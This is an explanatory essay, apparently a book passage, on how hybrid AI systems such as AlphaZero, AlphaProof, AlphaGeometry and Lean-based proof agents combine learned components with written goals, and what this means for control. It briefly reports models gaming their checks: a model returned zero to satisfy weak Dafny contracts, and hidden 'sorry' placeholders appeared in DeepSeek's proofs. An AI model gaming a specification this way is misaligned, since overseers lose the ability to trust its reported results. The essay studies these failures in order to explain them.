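By 2024 networks could play strong chess without tree search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a network with 270 million parameters that learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations of 15 billion moves. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. A newer Leela network, BT4, also plays at grandmaster level when it just picks its most probable move, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

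Search still adds a great deal, especially to a small network. Braun's has only 6.3 million parameters:

| Simulations per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The strongest chess programs also still combine search with a network. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 computer-chess ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, which are on a different scale from Lichess's and Braun's. In chess, then, explicit search takes time but improves performance.

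A network without a search may still do some planning internally. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) builds on a 2024 finding that Leela's network uses information about the player's next move but one when choosing the current move. Cruz mainly tested this by feeding the network a slightly altered position, copying its internal activity for one square into its processing of the original position, and measuring how much less likely the right move became. Copying the activity for squares that mattered only several moves later often had a large effect. He found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though they were weak at that distance. The network also seemed to consider alternative lines, because when he disrupted the squares involved in one line, it often switched to the other.

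This matters for control because the rules don't score the positions a network considers internally. With an explicit tree search, an engineer can print the tree, find the position that decided the choice, and see whether its score came from the rules or from the network. Cruz needed specialised experiments to learn even roughly how far ahead the network was looking. In Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles, the network's internal look-ahead found the right move, but later processing overrode it.

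### Why games are a favourable case

Games give a designer a scoring rule that covers every finished game, takes almost no computation to apply and is correct by definition. AlphaZero's training applied this rule to 44 million games of chess. The symbols also need no grounding, because software gives the program the exact position of every piece. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, has a similar advantage in mathematics, where a proof checker does the scoring.

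Few other tasks offer all of this. A warehouse could score deliveries automatically, but a simulator might leave out the accidents that the warehouse's owners most want to prevent. No rule can score an assistant's help with a difficult letter, even after the reply has come, so a designer would have to train another network to estimate the score. The system would then have no equivalent of AlphaZero's finished games, whose results don't depend on anything the network has learned.

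## AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry: goals stated as theorems

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to the proof assistant Lean, with a finished proof in place of a finished game. Its goal is a formal statement, and Lean checks whether the system has proved it. AlphaGeometry, also from Google DeepMind, proves theorems about plane figures with a simpler kind of learned guidance. In both systems, the written goal defines success. The harder step is turning a question in ordinary language into the right formal statement, which someone must do first.

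### How AlphaProof searches

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) treats proving as a one-player game. The position is Lean's tactic state, which lists the facts available so far and the goals that remain. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes that state. For the statement "if P and Q, then Q and P", one tactic assumes "P and Q" and leaves "Q and P" to prove. A second tactic splits that goal into the subgoals Q and P, and each follows from the assumption. When no goals remain, Lean's kernel can check the whole proof.

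A network with 3 billion parameters takes the tactic state, suggests tactics to try, and estimates how many more the proof needs. As in AlphaZero, a tree search uses the suggestions and the estimate to choose which partial proofs to extend.

The goal "prove this" doesn't specify how long the proof may be. AlphaProof's reward favors short proofs by subtracting 1 for every tactic, so a proof with six tactics in a row gets −6. The reward for the AlphaZero agent that wasted moves in Hex had no such penalty.

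Splitting a goal complicates the count, because the system then has to prove every subgoal. Hubert and colleagues define the return at a split as the minimum over the subgoals, so only the longest branch counts. Compare two ways of splitting the same goal, where the split itself takes one tactic:

| Tactics needed for the two subgoals | Tactics in total | Tactics in the longest branch |
|---|---|---|
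| 5 and 5 | 11 | 6 |
| 8 and 1 | 10 | 9 |

A reward that added up all the tactics would favour the second split, but AlphaProof's favours the first, which encourages the system to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty. At a split, the search also prioritises the unproved subgoal that looks hardest. That makes sense because proving an easy subgoal doesn't help if another one can't be proved.

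These choices affect which proof AlphaProof finds and how quickly, but not what counts as a proof. AlphaZero has to commit to each move before it knows how the game will end, so a wrong value can make it lose. AlphaProof runs a single search, without committing to any move, until it finds a proof or disproof or uses up its budget. If the network overrates a hopeless line, the search wastes time there and may end without a result, but it can't report a false statement as proved as long as Lean's checking is sound.

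To work on one subgoal at a time, the search fills in the others with a placeholder axiom. Hubert and colleagues therefore run each finished proof through ordinary Lean again and confirm that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The same check would have caught the hidden "sorry" in DeepSeek's proofs, but it would not catch a fault in Lean's kernel.

### Practice on statements that may be wrong

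A chess program can practise from the same starting position every game, but a theorem prover needs many different problems. AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written proofs from mathlib, Lean's main library. There were far too few formal problems for the reinforcement learning that followed, so Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate problems into formal statements. It produced some 80 million statements from about 1 million problems, making several attempts at each problem.

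The translations were correct only 60% of the time in a test on 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for school students. Accuracy was 81.3% in algebra but only 33.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

Hubert and colleagues used the statements whether or not they matched the originals, because even a mistranslation is a definite statement that a prover can try to settle. AlphaProof received each one with a random instruction to prove or disprove it, and the network learned only from attempts that Lean had verified. Once the system had disproved a statement, it never practised on it again, and it gave lower priority to statements it had proved several times in a row. Mistranslations are often false or trivial, so many of them would have taken up little practice time.

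This explains why bad statements did less harm here than the weak contracts did in Tan's experiment with Dafny. Tan wanted a model that wrote useful programs, and it learned nothing about writing them by returning zero to satisfy a contract. AlphaProof only had to learn to prove or disprove whatever statement it received, while someone else had to make sure it was the right statement.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the problem. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the statement, such as special cases, generalisations and possible stepping stones, and AlphaProof trains on them together with the original. A proof of a variant never counts as a proof of the original, so a useless variant only wastes computation.

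Hubert and colleagues measured the gains on three sets of problems that people had formalised: miniF2F, from school competitions; 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry; and problems from the Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. The budgets are averages per problem. A TPU is one of Google's AI processors.

| Method | Budget | miniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
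| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the IMO problems, 360 times as much search raised the share solved by about 10 percentage points. Training on variants added another 15 points but used a thousand times as much compute as the longer search. With the most compute, AlphaProof solved more than 70% of the problems in algebra and number theory but only 20.3% in combinatorics. Preparing the system also took about 80,000 TPU days for the main reinforcement learning and about 100,000 for translating the practice problems.

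### The 2024 Olympiad

At the 2024 IMO, experts formalised the five non-geometry problems by hand as soon as the organisers released them. The judges had advised that proving the formal statements mattered more than translating them. The experts were unable to formalise one combinatorics problem on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalised three of the five problems.

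Four of the problems asked contestants to find an answer as well as prove it, for example "find all functions such that...". A theorem has to contain its answer, so Gemini proposed 500 candidates per problem, each producing a different theorem. AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth. This comes close to the test of editing a goal and watching the result, because only the answer in the statement changed between candidates, and the outcome depended on whether that answer was right.

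AlphaProof proved three of the five problems, two in algebra and one in number theory, after two to three days of training on each. One of the three was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. AlphaGeometry 2, the improved version of AlphaGeometry, proved the contest's one geometry problem, the fourth, within 19 seconds of receiving its formal statement.

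Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave all four solutions full marks. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a total of 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Students read the problems themselves and have two sessions of four and a half hours. The systems did not work under those conditions, so the result shows only that their proofs reached a silver-medal standard. The result is also dated, since general language models using Lean settled 22% to 30% of 492 open conjectures in *OEIS Open* (2026), compared with 9% for the later AlphaProof Nexus.

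### A theorem that is true for the wrong reason

A small slip in formalising can remove the whole content of a problem. Suppose someone wants a proof that a² + b² − 2ab is never negative when a and b are natural numbers, meaning 0, 1, 2 and so on. The claim is true, because the expression equals (a − b)². A natural-looking Lean version is:

```
theorem never_negative (a b : ℕ) : 0 ≤ a^2 + b^2 - 2*a*b :=
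  Nat.zero_le _
```

The second line is the complete proof. It cites the library fact that every natural number is at least 0 and doesn't use squares. Lean's natural numbers (ℕ) have no negative members, so a subtraction that would go below zero gives 0 instead, and the result can't be negative whatever a and b are. For example, 3 − 5 = 0. The documentation in mathlib's *data.nat.psub* calls this 0 a "garbage value".

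Changing the 2 to a 3 shows that proving the theorem in Lean is little evidence for the intended claim. The claim is then false, since a = b = 1 gives 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, but Lean accepts the same one-line proof because it evaluates 2 − 3 as 0.

The author can fix this by declaring a and b to be integers (ℤ), for which 2 − 3 is −1, or by avoiding subtraction and writing 2ab ≤ a² + b². Either way, the proof needs some algebra, and the version with 3 in place of 2 can no longer be proved.

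A safety rule could fail in the same way. If a designer records a robot's distance from the nearest person as a natural number of metres and writes "keep at least two metres away" as 0 ≤ distance − 2, the rule holds even when the robot is touching someone.

People do make this mistake. In *confusing behavior of 'tauto'*, Homza (2022) asked a Lean forum why an automatic tactic had proved a statement he believed was false. Other users explained that the statement was true because subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero.

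The same convention can also make a true claim false. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* gives an example from a published benchmark. Let M contain every number of the form a² + 1 and N every number of the form b² − 4b + 5, with a and b positive whole numbers. In ordinary arithmetic N is {1, 2, 5, 10, ...}, which includes all of M, as the problem intends. In the Lean version, b² − 4b evaluates to zero when b is 1, 2 or 3, so N becomes {5, 10, 17, ...}. Nobody can prove the theorem because 2 is in M but not in N.

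An automatic scan for that audit flagged 796 subtractions of natural numbers that might go wrong in this way, across 13 releases of five benchmarks. That figure includes false alarms and counts some problems more than once because several releases share them. Some subtractions are harmless, and *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) gives the example of n² − 1 when n is odd, because n² is then at least 1.

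Such errors also come from sources other than subtraction. *Maestro* (2026), which describes a system that proved 22 benchmark statements false, includes a Putnam problem about whether f(1/2) is irrational. The formal version contained "f 1/2", which Lean interprets as f(1) divided by 2. Here f(1) is an infinite sum that grows without limit, and Lean gives such sums the value 0, so the statement to prove became that 0 is irrational. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Lean accepted a mistranslated proof because it defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0.

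A misstated theorem is harder to catch when it is trivial than when it is false, because a prover can prove it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, a closed and bounded set) reaches a maximum somewhere in the set. One faulty version swaps the phrases "there is a point x" and "for every point y", so it requires only that each y has some x where the function is at least as high. Choosing x to be y proves this immediately, and the prover reports "proved" just as it would for the real theorem.

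Provers can help find these errors. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* planned to run AlphaProof on their collection from time to time to look for them. In a talk about the project, Firsching and Lezeau gave the rule of thumb that a statement is probably wrong if either it or its negation is trivial to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of a problem by Paul Erdős, which showed that the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended. But only a careful reader can find a mistranslation that is as hard to prove or disprove as the original statement.

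### AlphaGeometry's added points

AlphaProof did not cover olympiad geometry because mathlib lacked many of the concepts, such as incircles, so experts couldn't easily state the problems in Lean. AlphaGeometry has its own small language for points, lines, circles and angles. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains the system with a triangle ABC in which AB = AC, where the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal.

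1. A deduction engine applies its rules of geometry and algebra to the premises until it reaches the goal or runs out of new facts. Here it runs out.
2. A language model suggests an extra point, D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again. Since BD = DC, the triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so the angles at B and C are equal.

If the engine fails again, the language model adds another point, for up to 16 rounds. A midpoint always exists, so adding D gives the engine more to reason from without assuming anything new about the triangle.

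The model learned to suggest points without seeing any human proofs. Software drew random figures, had the engine deduce everything it could about each, and traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. Sometimes a proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the theorem, and this became an example of a useful extra point. This process produced 100 million theorems, about 9 million of which had proofs that used extra points.

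AlphaGeometry keeps up to 512 candidate sequences of added points and ranks them by the score that the language model gave their text. That score depends on how well a construction fits the patterns in the training proofs. The system has no learned evaluator like AlphaZero's, so no part of the network is trained to predict how close a figure is to a solution. A poor ranking can discard a point that a proof needs, but the system accepts a solution only when the engine reaches the stated conclusion, however promising a figure looks.

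Trinh and colleagues tested it on 30 IMO problems and then removed or reduced parts of the system:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Wu's method, which turns geometry into polynomial equations | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry without its initial training on all the proofs | 21 |
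| AlphaGeometry without its final training on extra points | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry with a fifth of the training data | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry keeping 8 candidates instead of 512 | 21 |

With the language model, the system therefore solved 11 more problems than the engine did alone, and most of that gain remained after large cuts in data and search.

Later work suggests that symbolic methods could have supplied much of the gain. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) combined Wu's method with older deduction techniques and solved only four fewer problems than AlphaGeometry, without a neural network. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry raised the total to 27. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) solved 25 by adding points at random, and 28 with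 simple rules such as choosing a point where three lines meet. Its engine was also about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, so the two systems differed in more than how they chose points.

These results weaken the case that a hybrid needs a neural proposer for this task, but they also illustrate a benefit to designers of keeping the goal outside the proposer. Replacing a language model with random choice left the definition of success unchanged, although it affected how many theorems a system could prove.

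Duan and colleagues also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs is wrong. In its solution to the first problem of the 2020 IMO, the ninth step is valid only if the points M, N and E lie on a line, which the proof never establishes. They suspect a programming mistake and count 24 problems as solved. A bad point suggested by the language model can't have caused this error, because the engine makes the deductions. AlphaProof's search submits its proofs to Lean's separate kernel for checking, whereas AlphaGeometry relied on the same engine to find deductions and to ensure they were valid.

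Translating a problem for AlphaGeometry could also lose part of it. The first problem of the 2004 IMO is to prove that a certain point P lies between B and C. The formal goal required only that P lie on the line through B and C, and AlphaGeometry's proof doesn't guarantee that P is between them. The software checked which premises the proof used and found that one was unnecessary. The system had therefore proved a more general theorem than its translators wrote, but that theorem still didn't fully answer the original question.

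### What AlphaGeometry 2 could state

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes improvements to both AlphaGeometry's search and its language. The language can now express 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, including ones about moving points and about sums of angles or distances, up from 66% in the first system. It still can't express inequalities, three-dimensional figures or problems with an arbitrary number of points, so a designer can't give the system those problems as goals.

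The new engine is more than 300 times faster. Before the language model suggests a point, it now receives a list of what the engine has deduced, and several searches run side by side and share the facts they prove. Chervonyi and colleagues turned the 45 IMO geometry problems of that period into 50 formal ones, splitting some in two. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50, compared with 27 for the first version and 16 for the new engine alone. Chervonyi and colleagues estimate that an average gold medallist would solve about 41.

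"Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2" calls the need to translate problems into formal language by hand a major weakness of AlphaGeometry and similar systems. To automate this step, the team had Gemini translate each problem five times and then combine the results. This worked for 33 of the 44 problems they tried and was most reliable on the easier ones. As with the planner in LLM+P, a person still has to compare each translation with the original.

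## How hybrids have compared with general learning methods

Within a year of AlphaProof's silver medal, general-purpose language models had earned a higher score at the same contest. AI researchers have seen specialised systems lose their lead this way since the 1970s. If systems with written goals tend to lose their lead for the same reasons, a designer who insists on a written goal will have a weaker product, and competitors are unlikely to do the same.

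### What the bitter lesson covers

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, gave the best-known account of the pattern in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that general methods that can use more computation eventually perform best, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, building human knowledge into a program helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off and a method based on search or learning eventually overtakes the program. The first three columns of the table below summarise his four cases, and the last adds what counted as success in each.

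| Field | Knowledge that researchers built in | What overtook it | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game | Deep search, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | Winning under the rules |
| Go | Human understanding, to reduce the need for search | Search with learning from self-play | Winning under the rules |
| Speech recognition | Facts about words, phonemes and the vocal tract | Statistical models, then deep learning | The right words |
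| Computer vision | Hand-designed features such as edges | Neural networks | The right labels |

The last column stayed the same when the methods changed. In chess, deep search beat hand-written strategy at reaching checkmate, a goal that people had also defined by hand. These cases are therefore evidence against writing down how to reach a goal, but very little evidence against writing down the goal itself. Sutton doesn't discuss goals, but he names search as one of the two methods that scale, and search needs a test of success, whether written or learned.

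The warehouse robot's goal, "Parcel 17 is at bay 4", takes one line to write and doesn't become a handicap when computers get faster. A hand-written table of what happens when the robot pushes, turns or brakes on each kind of floor is the sort of knowledge that learning has usually replaced. The zone rule serves a purpose other than faster delivery, so the owners may accept it even if it slows the robot by 5%. Sutton's cases can't show that this choice is wrong, since they compare only performance.

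Sutton also argues in the essay that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe those contents, such as space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. What people want is part of the contents of their minds, so by the same reasoning a hand-written account of human values would always be incomplete. That supports the old objection that human purposes are hard to write down. The argument is much weaker for a goal such as checkmate, which people invented and could define exactly.

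### Puzzles and compositional tests

Hybrids had an early success in answering questions about pictures. CLEVR, a benchmark from 2017, asks about images of simple solid shapes, for example whether there are more cubes than red things. By 2018, hybrids that turned each question into a short program and ran it on a list of detected objects got more than 99% right. But a neural network that wrote no programs got about 99% in the same year, so the benchmark soon stopped separating the two approaches. A later system, ViperGPT, which Chiatti and colleagues describe, also writes a program for each question, and the program calls learned vision modules.

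SCAN, a 2018 test of compositional language, checks whether a system that has learned commands such as "jump" and "walk twice" can carry out new and longer combinations of them. Ordinary networks did badly on the longer commands. By 2020, hybrids reached 100% after training on thousands of examples. But by 2022, a language model got more than 99% of the longer commands right with a prompt that contained 14 examples and told it to break each command into parts.

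Hybrids still do well against learned systems of similar size on problems like these. Marra and colleagues cite a hybrid that generalised better than neural baselines from short sums to long ones, and from fewer to more disks in the Tower of Hanoi, much as in the Tufts study. They call such results encouraging but limit the claim to structured settings.

François Chollet's ARC puzzles, first published in 2019, provide the longest record of this comparison. In each puzzle, the solver sees three to five pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores on the first version stayed below 20% until 2024. By February 2026 the best general model exceeded 96%. The harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025.

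| System on ARC-AGI-2 | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, contest winner with limited computing | 2025 | 24.0% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Poetiq's refinement loop around Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 54% | $30 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | By February 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| Fields Model, contest winner | December 2026 | 91.25% | |

Poetiq's system repeatedly revised candidate programs, which briefly gave it a clear lead over models working alone. A newer model then passed it at less than half the cost. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which describes an elaborate ensemble of models, similarly reports that models released after its December 2025 deadline had already narrowed the ensemble's lead at a fraction of the cost.

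*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the contest's private puzzles with programs that run offline. It attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning and to adapting models during the test. These explanations have very different implications, but the report gives no way to separate their contributions, so we can't tell from the last row which approach won.

Across the 82 approaches that Vahdati and colleagues surveyed, program synthesis, neurosymbolic and purely neural systems all scored two to three times lower on the benchmark's second version than on its first. Advocates of explicit programs had expected them to cope better with new combinations of familiar steps, but these results showed no sign of that.

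The third version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, launched in full in March 2026, consists of interactive games without stated rules or goals. In a July 2025 preview, the best AI system scored 12.58%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard surrounding software, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With OpenAI's own surrounding software, it scored 99.9%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The surrounding software clearly still matters a great deal, though it may not remain a separate product for long. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, predicts that the best general ideas from such software will be built into the models that companies sell, as happened with OpenAI's o1.

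In these games, the official prompt tells the model that its goal is to win, and the model has to work out what winning means. A high score therefore shows that a model is good at inferring hidden goals, but not whether it would keep to a goal that its designers had written down.

### Olympiad mathematics after AlphaProof

In 2025 Google DeepMind entered a general reasoning model, Gemini Deep Think, in the International Mathematical Olympiad instead of AlphaProof. It solved five of the six problems completely and reached the gold-medal standard, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four the year before. An OpenAI model also reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Both companies' models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so no formal statement defined success and people had to judge the answers.

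Sang-il Oum, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told the newspaper that the formal route was slower because AlphaProof had to prove from scratch any theorem missing from Lean's library, while Deep Think could cite known results as a mathematician would. He expected the gap to shrink as the library grew.

Formal methods remained competitive, though. The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025) reports that Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal standard at the same Olympiad with solutions checked in Lean. A year later, the formal approach no longer needed a specialised network. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave an off-the-shelf Anthropic model access to Lean and let it delegate parts of a proof to copies of itself. This system,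 EasyProver, proved formal versions of all six problems from the 2026 Olympiad and 669 of 672 Putnam problems without extra training. AlphaProof had managed 56.1% on its own set of Putnam problems after extensive specialised training.

Sutton would predict how the proposer changed. A general network replaced one specialised for theorem proving, and EasyProver's parent agent chooses which lines of attack to pursue by reading what its helpers found, whereas AlphaProof relied on learned numerical estimates. EasyProver still uses a checker. It freezes the theorem's statement before the search starts and accepts a proof only if it passes comparator, the Lean tool for checking suspect proofs.

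### Theorem-proving agents in 2026

The largest projects of 2026 used the same division of labour. Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the Lean programming language. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents used a general-purpose research model and finished in 11 days in August, producing 13 million lines of Lean. People occasionally commented on priorities, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

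The agents also needed written goals of their own. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* says that in early attempts the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. Agents wrote these intermediate statements, and other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early.

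A mistake in an intermediate statement did much less harm in the Fermat project than it would in most agent systems. If a planning agent at an airline gives its helper the wrong subgoal, the helper may cancel the wrong booking. A wrong lemma in the Fermat project wasted some effort, but it couldn't get a faulty proof of the final theorem accepted, because Lean accepts a theorem only if everything it depends on is proved. A single line written by people therefore set the goal for about 29,500 machine-written theorems. The finished proof passed checks by comparator, which confirmed that the statement matched the one already in Lean's main library, and by nanoda, an independent kernel.

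Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a still larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Over 24 days, the company's staff directed dozens of agents that produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work turned up 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the agents' proof takes a different route.

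The statement of the goal is harder to check here than in Fermat's case, where a reader only needs to know what a power is. Under the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptional groups. To be sure that Lean has checked the intended theorem, a reader has to trust or inspect the definitions of all these families and groups.

Some successes of 2026 began without a formal goal. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports results that an internal version of Astra found using about $2,000 of computation in total. People and the model wrote the arguments up as papers before the model formalised them in Lean. The checker confirmed the results but, according to OpenAI, was not used to decide what the model looked for.

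### Whether the leading systems are already neurosymbolic

Supporters of hybrids respond to the bitter lesson by arguing that the winning systems were themselves hybrids. Chiatti and colleagues argue that neurosymbolic AI is not a niche field, because it includes Google DeepMind's Alpha systems, language models that use tools, and networks with physical laws built into them. Marra and colleagues say that solvers and proof checkers are already central to frontier models. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad, who directs a mathematics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, says that companies are interested in AI for mathematics because people are recognising that the key to general intelligence is to combine machine learning's insights with mathematical precision.

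The reply is right about the Alpha systems, but it gets weaker as the definition of a hybrid gets wider. Chiatti and colleagues let any computer program serve as the symbolic part, so they count even a commercial product that surrounds a network with ordinary code. Almost every deployed AI system meets that standard, so the success of these systems can't be evidence for any particular way of building one. Chiatti and colleagues also accept that industry has deployed products without formal neurosymbolic methods.

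Much of this dispute is about labels, as the example of convolution shows. Convolution is a design that makes a network look for the same pattern everywhere in an image. Sutton mentions it as nearly all that remains of built-in knowledge in modern vision, while Chiatti and colleagues mention it as an example of building knowledge in, though both agree about what the network contains.

For a designer who wants control, it matters more what the explicit part holds.

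| The explicit part holds | Examples | Record against general methods |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how for reaching the goal | Chess strategy, hand-designed vision features | Overtaken |
| The goal | AlphaZero, EasyProver, the Fermat agents | Among the best, where an exact test of success exists |
| A service the model can call | Language models with search, code or a solver | Among the best across many kinds of work |

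Classical planners, which use a written goal and a written description of every action, don't fit neatly into one row. Gemini 3.1 Pro now performs about as well as the best of them on standard planning problems, but it uses far more computation.

Tool-calling systems have a good record over the widest range of tasks, but they help designers least in specifying a goal, because the goal stays in an English prompt. Hybrids that hold a formal goal have an equally good record over a much narrower range: games, formal mathematics and some verified software. General models have also reached gold standard in mathematics without a formal goal, so the formal goal wasn't what made the hybrids capable. In 2025 a formal goal still slowed a system down, but by late 2026 a designer could add one to a general model with very little loss of performance, provided the task already had a formal statement.

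### Evidence from across the field

Hybrids look less impressive in surveys than in the famous examples. Vahdati and colleagues collected 80 papers on ARC through a systematic search, and only 65 of them included rigorous evaluations on standard test sets, even though the field is built around a public benchmark. Rader and Russo found that most datasets in their field have simple inputs, which is another reason for caution.

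Some of the field's main promises also remain unproven. Researchers have long hoped that explicit knowledge would let smaller networks learn from less data. Chiatti and colleagues cite substantial gains in data efficiency over purely neural baselines, but Marra and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still call the general idea a research hypothesis. They write that competing with industry to build the next widely used application "looks difficult" in most cases, because private companies have much more data and computing power. This reasonably explains the lack of large demonstrations, but without them nobody knows how many of the published methods would work at that scale.

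### Computation and expert time

Exact reasoning about uncertain symbols can take a lot of computation. The semantic loss is based on a kind of sum called weighted model counting, which gives the probability that a rule holds. Marra and colleagues point out that computing this sum exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem in a large class of counting problems. No known method is fast in all cases. The 21 yes-or-no symbols in the BDD-OIA driving data allow about 2 million combinations, and 40 symbols would allow about 1.1 trillion.

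Software can sometimes avoid listing the combinations by compiling the rules into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications that shares work between them. Each calculation then takes time proportional to the circuit's size, but in the worst case that size grows exponentially with the rules.

Marra and colleagues object to the conclusion that such systems can't scale, and they list several approximations, some of which suit a designer who wants guarantees better than others do. One kind of algorithm computes a lower and an upper limit on the probability and narrows the gap between them as it runs. Suppose a warehouse has to close its packing zone whenever the chance that someone is inside exceeds 1%. Once the lower limit reaches 3%, the system can close the zone without calculating the exact probability. Another method trains a neural network to estimate the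 answer. This is fast, but it replaces an exact calculation with a learned estimate, and exactness was a large part of the reason for having an explicit component.

The other main drawback is the expert time required. Ganguly and colleagues explain that a single software-verification task needs a formal statement of what the program should do, a formal model of the program and a proof obligation worth meeting. Writing these takes skill in programming, specification and theorem proving, so existing benchmarks contain only hundreds of tasks. Their pipeline uses an agent to write the specifications and produced 11,533 candidates for 2,045 programs. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 within half an hour each. That is far below its score on contest mathematics, but the pipeline is designed to generate some false statements, so 100% may not have been possible.

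The pipeline also partially checks its specifications. The agent is asked to write some properties that should hold and some that should fail, and a mistake is revealed if the prover refutes one that should hold or proves one that should fail. But a statement that is true and too weak passes this check, as the cowbell contract would have.

Agents have greatly reduced the work of writing formal proofs but have not done the same for checking that a formal statement means what people intended, which still takes specialists. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* reports that translating a proof by hand can take months or years, whereas the company Math, Inc. gave its system only the paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions and got back about 120,000 lines of working Lean. When OpenAI announced a proof of one part of the Yang–Mills problem, about the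 mathematical foundations of particle physics, a committee of five outside physicists had to confirm that the Lean version matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they declared themselves satisfied 15 days after the announcement but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language.

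## Hybrids in use, and what their written rules cover

Few companies can ask a committee of physicists whether a formal statement means what it was intended to mean. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a cheaper way to check this for company policies, as well as a rule layer that limits what AI agents may do. Several autonomous-driving companies use written rules to check their learned driving systems. These products show what designers choose to write down when a system has to work for paying customers.

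### Checking a chatbot against a policy

AWS's Automated Reasoning checks compare a language model's answer with a written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (by An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom work for AWS) explains the process using a park's admission fees as an example.

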